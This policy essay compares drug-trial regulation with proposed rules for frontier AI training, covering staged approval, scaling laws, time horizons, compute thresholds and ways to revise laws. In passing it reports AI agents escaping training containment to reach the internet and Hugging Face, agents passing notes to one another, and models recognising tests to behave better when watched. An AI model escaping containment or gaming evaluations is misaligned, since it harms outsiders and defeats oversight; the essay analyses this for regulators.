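In January 2016 a trial in Rennes, France, went wrong at a later stage. Earlier volunteers had taken single doses and smaller repeated doses of a drug called BIA 10-2474 without serious harm. The next group took 50 mg every day. One man went to hospital on the evening of his fifth dose, and staff gave the other five their next dose the following morning. The man died, and the other five also went to hospital.

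The 2007 guideline had concentrated on the first dose, but in this trial the danger came from repeated doses. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA publishes revised guidelines to reduce risk in first-in-human clinical trials* reports that the death prompted the European Medicines Agency to revise its advice. The agency's revised *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) covers the largest dose, the move from single to repeated doses, and rules for stopping. It also requires the company to say how uncertain it is about the drug and how the trial will deal with that uncertainty.

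After each accident, regulators added rules against what had just gone wrong, but they didn't anticipate the next failure. Each time, they kept the basic system, in which a company files a plan, starts small and stops if something unexpected happens. That system required much less foresight than the rules about doses.

### Copying the system for AI

Several proposals would apply the drug model to AI. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published *Safe before sale*, which recommends FDA-style oversight during development, with approval gates and developers responsible for showing that their systems are safe. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider the FDA a model for controlling development in stages. They argue that contact with the regulator at every stage would mean fewer risks appear after approval. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring permission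 before training and again before release.

The staged permission used in drug trials carries over fairly well to AI training. A developer might train 100 agents without a network connection, then 1,000 with a few tools, and then 20,000, filing a more detailed plan before each increase. The regulator could let each stage begin after 30 days unless it objected, and impose a hold if an agent did something the plan hadn't predicted. This would be a large change for developers that start tens of thousands of practice environments at once.

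Each stage would have to be long enough for trouble to appear. In OpenAI's case, two weeks passed between the first note an agent left for others and the first time an agent reached the internet. If the first stage had lasted ten days, it would have ended with one odd message and no escape. A regulator could ask the developer to justify the length of each stage, as European regulators do for the wait between volunteers in drug trials.

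Other parts of the system depend on facts about drugs that aren't true of AI models. The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, so it can weigh the drug's risks against its benefits for that use. Hair loss and nausea may be acceptable in a cancer drug but not in a headache pill. A general-purpose model has no single use to weigh its risks against. Doctors may also prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, but a trained person still decides whether the risk is worth taking. A regulator could instead approve particular kinds of access to a model, such as use by the developer's staff on computers without an internet connection.

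A drug also has a fixed composition. The FDA accepts that a company will change how it makes a drug during the trials, but the active molecule stays the same, so what doctors learn from the first 60 volunteers still applies to the next 600. Training changes a model continually, and the purpose of the run is to give it new abilities, so a developer may learn little about the model in the sixth week from a test in the second. Medical devices are a better comparison. Since the end of 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a plan for changing a device along with the device itself, and makers of machine-learning software use this to update their products without applying again. But those plans describe limited changes to a product with a known purpose, such as retraining a program that reads X-rays, whereas a frontier developer would have to describe abilities it can't yet predict.

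The third difference is who can be harmed. Volunteers in a drug trial have agreed to take a risk, doctors watch them, and the harm normally stops with the people who took the drug. The London trial was a disaster for six men, but the harm could not have spread to the rest of the hospital. A model that escapes during training harms outsiders who never agreed to take part. Hugging Face's staff, for example, did not know that an experiment was going on. AI developers therefore have to rely on containment where drug companies rely on choosing and watching volunteers. A developer has to show before the experiment begins that it can contain it, whereas a drug company mostly has to show that the trial is reasonably safe for the participants.

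A drug company can also estimate risks because it can count the people who take the drug. If 3,000 people take it and none has a certain reaction, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 patients will have that reaction. Rarer reactions appear only after approval, when many more people take the drug, and the FDA can then withdraw the drug. Discovering risks this way is tolerable for drugs because even a fatal reaction usually kills patients one at a time, but an AI model could cause a catastrophe before anyone knew it was capable of one.

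Recalls are harder for AI, too. In 1937 the FDA and others recovered over 234 of the 240 gallons of Massengill's elixir, nearly 98%, and the rest killed more than 100 people. But nobody could make more elixir from a leftover bottle. If a developer has published a model's weights, or a thief has copied them, recovering 98% of the copies achieves almost nothing, because anyone who has one of the rest can copy it again.

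### The price of waiting

Critics of the FDA usually say that its caution delays good drugs. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 amendments had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the American market. Other researchers have disputed how much of the fall was due to the law, since the number of new drugs had already begun to drop. But regulators do have a bias toward caution, because newspapers name the victims when a harmful drug is approved, while people who die waiting for a good one seldom know that it existed. An AI regulator would probably have the same bias, which is an argument for letting experiments proceed by default and requiring formal approval only for the steps that expose the most people.

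Leaving aside the constitutional arguments about licensing, Mark and Scher think the biggest obstacle to an approval regime is that agencies make rules much more slowly than AI advances. Drug companies' long wait for a definition of an adequate trial supports their view.

However, the IND rules don't need rewriting for every new kind of drug, because the plans filed under them can change more quickly. The rules require enough animal and laboratory evidence to conclude that a trial is reasonably safe, and they let the tests vary with the trial. Guidance describes the tests, the company chooses among them, and the FDA has 30 days to disagree. But the reviewers have to be able to spot a bad plan in that time, and authorisation doesn't guarantee that a trial is safe. The British regulator had authorised the 2006 London trial.

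## Why writing the standard in advance is hard, and ways round it

Reviewers can spot a bad plan for a training run only if they have some idea of what the run will produce. Developers can forecast one property of a planned model very well, which is how accurately it will predict text after pretraining. They measure this by the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the fragment of text that actually comes next. Loss falls along a smooth curve as computation rises:

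L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

C is the computation in FLOP, and L(C) is the loss after a run of that size. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, because text can't be predicted perfectly. Researchers find E, a and b by fitting the curve to small runs. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the commonly used version, which has separate terms for the number of parameters and the amount of data.

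Suppose E is 1.7, b is 0.15 and a small run ends with a loss of 2.1, which is 0.4 above E. A run with 100 times the computation multiplies that 0.4 by 100^(−0.15), or about 0.5, so the developer can expect a loss of 1.9. The model will then typically give the correct fragment a probability of about 15% (e^−1.9) instead of 12% (e^−2.1). The developer can work this out before paying for the large run, but the formula forecasts only prediction error, so it doesn't show whether a model that predicts text this well can also break into a company's network.

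The curve also depends on training methods staying the same. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Over the nine months to November, the old trend predicted a fall of about 0.017, but the new one gives 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

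In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues for a fairly mundane explanation of the change, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then two years of ordinary research reached its models at once. Broad measures of capability did not show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output. Whatever the cause, a law that relied on the 2025 trend would have been out of date within months.

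### From loss to abilities

Researchers disagree about how well anyone can predict a model's score on a particular task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On some of the others, scores got worse as loss improved, and on some they stayed flat and then jumped. Measuring loss on a different sample of text could reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

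A team at Apple did better by leaving loss out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a curve straight from computation to accuracy, Q, on 12 benchmarks:

−ln Q = A ÷ C^α

If a model answers 37% of questions correctly and α is 0.3, training with ten times as much computation halves −ln Q from 1 to 0.5, and accuracy rises to 61%. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve to smaller runs and used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Their predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average.

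The conditions were favourable, though. The team controlled the training recipe, used benchmarks such as school mathematics and short programming problems, and did not train the models with RL. Its largest model had 17 billion parameters and was trained on 350 billion tokens. That took about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 1/2,800 of California's threshold.

Forecasts also work only over a limited range. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found, for one family of models and one benchmark, that forecasts were useful if they included models with at least about a hundredth of the target model's computation. Another method has a shorter range but can predict abilities that appear suddenly. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models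 than it otherwise would. They could then predict whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times the computation.

Developers may also get some warning during a run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tests forecasts of when an ability will emerge, and reports no false alarms in 18 runs that the researchers had altered to prevent the ability from emerging. This is promising, but a method with a 15% false-alarm rate would still produce no false alarms in 18 runs about 5% of the time.

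Predicting behaviour is harder than predicting skill. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions, in which a forecaster sees the training data and predicts which failures the model will develop. If forecasters become good at this, a safety plan could require a developer to correct its data before training. But the questions concern fine-tuning, which is a much smaller change to a model than months of reinforcement learning.

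People who forecast by judgement have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated when models would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The median estimate was after 2030. When the researchers then gave the test to existing models, the models had already reached that level. Forecasters did better on most AI benchmarks in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The exception was a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

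A surprising test score doesn't always mean more danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts of a trial that measured whether AI models helped people do real laboratory work. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak.

### What a delay costs

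METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the trend continued, that would allow five doublings, a 32-fold increase. A time horizon of ten hours for the best model when the Act became law would grow to 320 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work, by the time most of it took effect.

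| Wait | Example | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | The FDA's review of a plan for a first human trial | 0.3 | 1.2-fold |
| 1 year | California's yearly recommendations on SB 53's definitions | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| 18 months | The delay before most of the SAFE AI Act applies | 5 | 32-fold |
| 2 years | The review that the drafters of the EU's safety chapter recommended | 6.7 | 100-fold |
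| 6 years | An average European standard | 20 | 1,000,000-fold |

The last row is not credible, because a million times ten hours is about 5,000 years of full-time work. Long before tasks reach that length, the trend will presumably slow or task length will stop being a useful measure.

Even the 32-fold figure does not mean that models will be 32 times as capable or as dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's method in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error of 10% would put the growth over 18 months between 23-fold and 47-fold.

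A more serious criticism is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if performance on real work followed the same trend, it would be about 18 months behind performance on the benchmark. Naam thinks it is also improving more slowly. This is a good reason not to write a task length into a law, but delay is still a concern because AI models have already broken into Hugging Face.

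### What compute thresholds miss

Developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computation, so models trained below a fixed compute threshold become more capable over time, and the threshold misses some that it should catch. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, and a model trained with 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP and 2025 methods would match one trained with 10^26 FLOP and 2019 methods, yet fall below even the EU's threshold.

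Patel and Han used runs of up to 10^19 FLOP and fairly easy tests, so the figure for frontier models could be quite different. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some new methods help very little in small runs and much more in large ones. This also makes it harder for a developer to forecast a large run from small ones.

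Later training widens the gap. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from RL. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. SB 53 counts the computation used for RL. But adding it to the total makes sense only if a FLOP of RL improves a model about as much as a FLOP of pretraining, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

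What a model can do also depends on how people use it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links faster progress to heavier use of reinforcement learning and to more computation when models answer questions. Progress did not speed up on one index where models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. A threshold for training computation doesn't account for what a model gains from extra attempts and tools after training.

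In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests using loss as a shared measure instead. Each developer would commit to limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss would at least reflect better data and methods, which a compute threshold ignores.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but pointed out that loss leaves out RL. Lorica summarises this reply as saying that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of RL, and that they could spend the wait finding better ways to train. Replacing pretraining with more RL would be worse, because models act on real computers during RL and seldom do in pretraining. Mowshowitz adds that companies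 divide text into tokens differently, which makes their losses hard to compare.

A law could keep the compute threshold and add a second criterion for which models it covers. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for papers submitted to an AI conference. Its rules would apply to claims about any model above a compute threshold, and to any paper that reports testing for certain dangerous capabilities, however small the model. A legislature that copied this directly would give small developers a reason not to test, since testing would bring their models under the law. It would do better to require a cheap screening test for every model above, say, 10^24 FLOP.

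### Tests that models recognise or outgrow

The screening test would have to work on models that may know they are taking it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI systems typically know when they are being tested, and they can and do choose to behave better when they know. METR's *Notes* describe a November study in which Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the alignment tests from the capability tests, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

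A fixed pass mark gets easier to meet as models improve and recognise more tests. Suppose a model breaks rules in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will break rules in 1% of tests (0.05 × 0.2). Its successor also breaks rules in 5% of real tasks but recognises 96% of tests, so it breaks rules in only 0.2% of tests (0.05 × 0.04). A law with a limit of 0.5% would stop the first model and pass the second.

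Models also become too capable for existing tests to measure. METR extended its set of tasks in January 2026, and by its next progress report the best models could complete nearly all of the new ones. Replacing the tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

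Studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous often finish after stronger models have appeared, as Anthropic found. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes estimating a new model's effect from its benchmark scores and from experiments on older models. This would be quick, but it would be least reliable for models that are very different from their predecessors, where regulators most need the answer.

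Legislators often can't see the best evidence either. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

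### Choosing the kind of rule

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The evidence dilemma that Singer and colleagues describe is a recent version of the same problem.

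Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. If a regulator bans internet access during training, it can lift the ban the next day and the developer will have lost some time, but published model weights can never be taken back. His advice therefore favours strict rules on steps that nobody can reverse, even on weak evidence.

Coglianese and Lazer's reasons for preferring management-based rules in some industries also show when the other kinds work. One prescribed measure may suit firms that are alike, and a performance rule suits results that a regulator can measure. Different parts of a training run meet different conditions:

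| Kind of rule | When it works | Does training meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | The regulator knows a measure that works for every firm | Yes for access controls and tamper-proof records, but not for methods of making a model behave well |
| Performance | An inspector can measure the result before anyone is hurt | Yes for the time taken to stop a run, but not for the chance of a catastrophe |
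| Management-based | Firms know their risks best, and the regulator can recognise a bad plan | Developers do know more, but regulators may lack the staff to judge their plans |
| Approval | The regulator can decide quickly, and a wrong yes is much worse than a wrong no | Probably for the most dangerous runs, if the regulator has enough experts |

Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum apply this reasoning to AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025). They think AI is too varied and changes too fast for guardrails, which are fixed barriers beside a known road. They prefer management-based rules, which they compare to a dog's leash. A leash allows movement in any direction but protects passers-by only if somebody holds it firmly. Under such rules, the AI company manages its own risks and also profits from moving faster, so the regulator has to check that the company keeps those risks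 under control.

There is some evidence that compulsory planning works. Lori Bennear (2007) compared factories in American states with and without laws that made firms plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Chemical releases fell further where planning was compulsory, but the difference faded after about six years, probably because firms made the cheap improvements first. A law on safety plans might likewise bring most of its benefit early and need firmer requirements later.

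*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) recommends that regulators of frontier AI start with broad principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, while closely monitoring how developers apply them and quickly building their own expertise. Specific rules, such as a set protocol for testing dangerous capabilities, would mostly come later. The recommendation assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

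Two years later, the assumptions still hold for judging whether a model has dangerous intentions, but less so for containment. Engineers already knew that an agent in training shouldn't be able to reach real systems, and OpenAI had monitors that it wasn't using when its agents broke out. By Schuett and colleagues' reasoning, containment may be ready for specific rules, though most capability tests are not.

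### Building revision into a law

A legislature that expects to get a rule wrong can plan from the start to revise it. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) call this planned adaptation. Under their definition, a regulator must both commit to revising the rule and take steps to produce the knowledge needed to revise it. They searched American environmental, health and safety regulation and found few programmes that did both.

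One of their examples is the limit on fine particles in the air. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review such limits every five years. When the agency set its first limit for the finest particles in 1997, industry objected that it relied on studies whose data were private. Congress paid for a large research programme. The Health Effects Institute, which the agency and carmakers fund, reanalysed the private data and confirmed the main findings in 2000. The agency then tightened the daily limit in 2006 and the yearly one in 2012.

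The reanalysis is a good precedent for AI because it let an independent body check confidential evidence for both sides. METR did something similar at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed to it. The schedule is a less encouraging precedent, since the review due after five years took nine. Even if AI reviews happened on time every year, task length could increase tenfold between them.

Delegation can be faster, because an agency or a standards body can change a rule without a new law. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is perhaps the best example. Countries first agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s. As evidence of damage grew, they agreed in 1990 to stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline to 1996. The treaty required expert assessments at least every four years and let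 its members tighten the limits on listed chemicals by vote, without every country having to ratify the change.

That worked partly because scientists could measure the ozone layer and manufacturers could develop substitutes. Delegation can also be slow. The EU's AI standards are late, and 19 years passed between the last two versions of DO-178, the aviation software standard. An AI statute could let an agency tighten a containment rule at once but loosen it only after an independent assessment.

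A law can also require a review after an incident. Aviation and drug regulators have often revised their rules this way, as they did after the TGN1412 trial, but this approach depends on the first serious accident being small enough to recover from. An AI law could require a review earlier, after a near miss or a failed forecast. If a model did far better on hacking tasks than its developer's plan had predicted, the agency would have to reconsider the threshold, even if nothing had escaped. These reviews would also produce a public record of how accurate developers' forecasts are.

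Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a rule, but they may fail to agree on a new one. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security required high-risk chemical plants to assess their weaknesses and follow a security plan, much as AI laws now require of developers. Congress let the department's authority expire in July 2023, so it could no longer enforce the plans. Legislators can also make temporary powers permanent. The Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, set expiry dates for 16 surveillance powers, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

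It would be safer for an AI law to let its numerical thresholds expire while keeping its duties in force. For example, a test score that exempts a developer from stronger safeguards might be valid for 12 months. If the agency hadn't renewed it by then, developers would have to use the stronger safeguards or show with other evidence that they didn't need them. Delay would then make the law stricter, which would give companies a reason to help the agency renew the threshold on time.

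### Limits now or later

The best argument for setting fixed limits now is that waiting may not make them easier to write. Kinniment and colleagues report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, and Anthropic found its own thresholds harder to apply as its models approached them. If this continues, legislators who wait for a settled science of testing could be further from having one in 2028 than they are today. Meanwhile, each company has a reason not to pause alone, as Anthropic said when it dropped its unconditional commitment to pause.

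Biologists once set strict limits before they understood the danger. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to hold off on some experiments combining DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could spread disease. After a conference at Asilomar in California, the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 that banned some experiments and set levels of physical containment for others. Further research suggested the danger was smaller than feared, and the agency began relaxing the guidelines within three years. The limits delayed some useful work, but they didn't stop the field from growing. However, less money was at stake than in AI, and the guidelines bound only institutions that took the agency's money.

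The best argument for waiting is that a bad limit can make AI more dangerous. A cap on pretraining loss could push companies towards reinforcement learning. A pass mark for good behaviour could be worse, because a developer that keeps adjusting a model until it passes may produce one that is very good at recognising tests. Legislators also find it hard to remove a rule once companies have built their work around it. The few people who can evaluate frontier models would spend their time on the tests in the statute. California is due to publish its first anonymised report on incidents in 2027, so even a short wait would provide better evidence.

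These objections apply strongly to limits on a model's loss or test scores, but only weakly to a rule that agents in training must have no route to the internet. Such a rule could slow some research, but it seems unlikely to make models more dangerous, and an agency could relax it if it proved unnecessary.

Some sceptics of AI regulation accept this distinction. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and would normally rely on existing laws. Lorica nevertheless supports concrete requirements for training security, calling it the least controversial of the current proposals, but is much more doubtful about banning recursive self-improvement, because nobody has defined it clearly enough to enforce a ban. For example, a developer would need to know whether it may let a coding agent run experiments on its training system and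 choose the best results.
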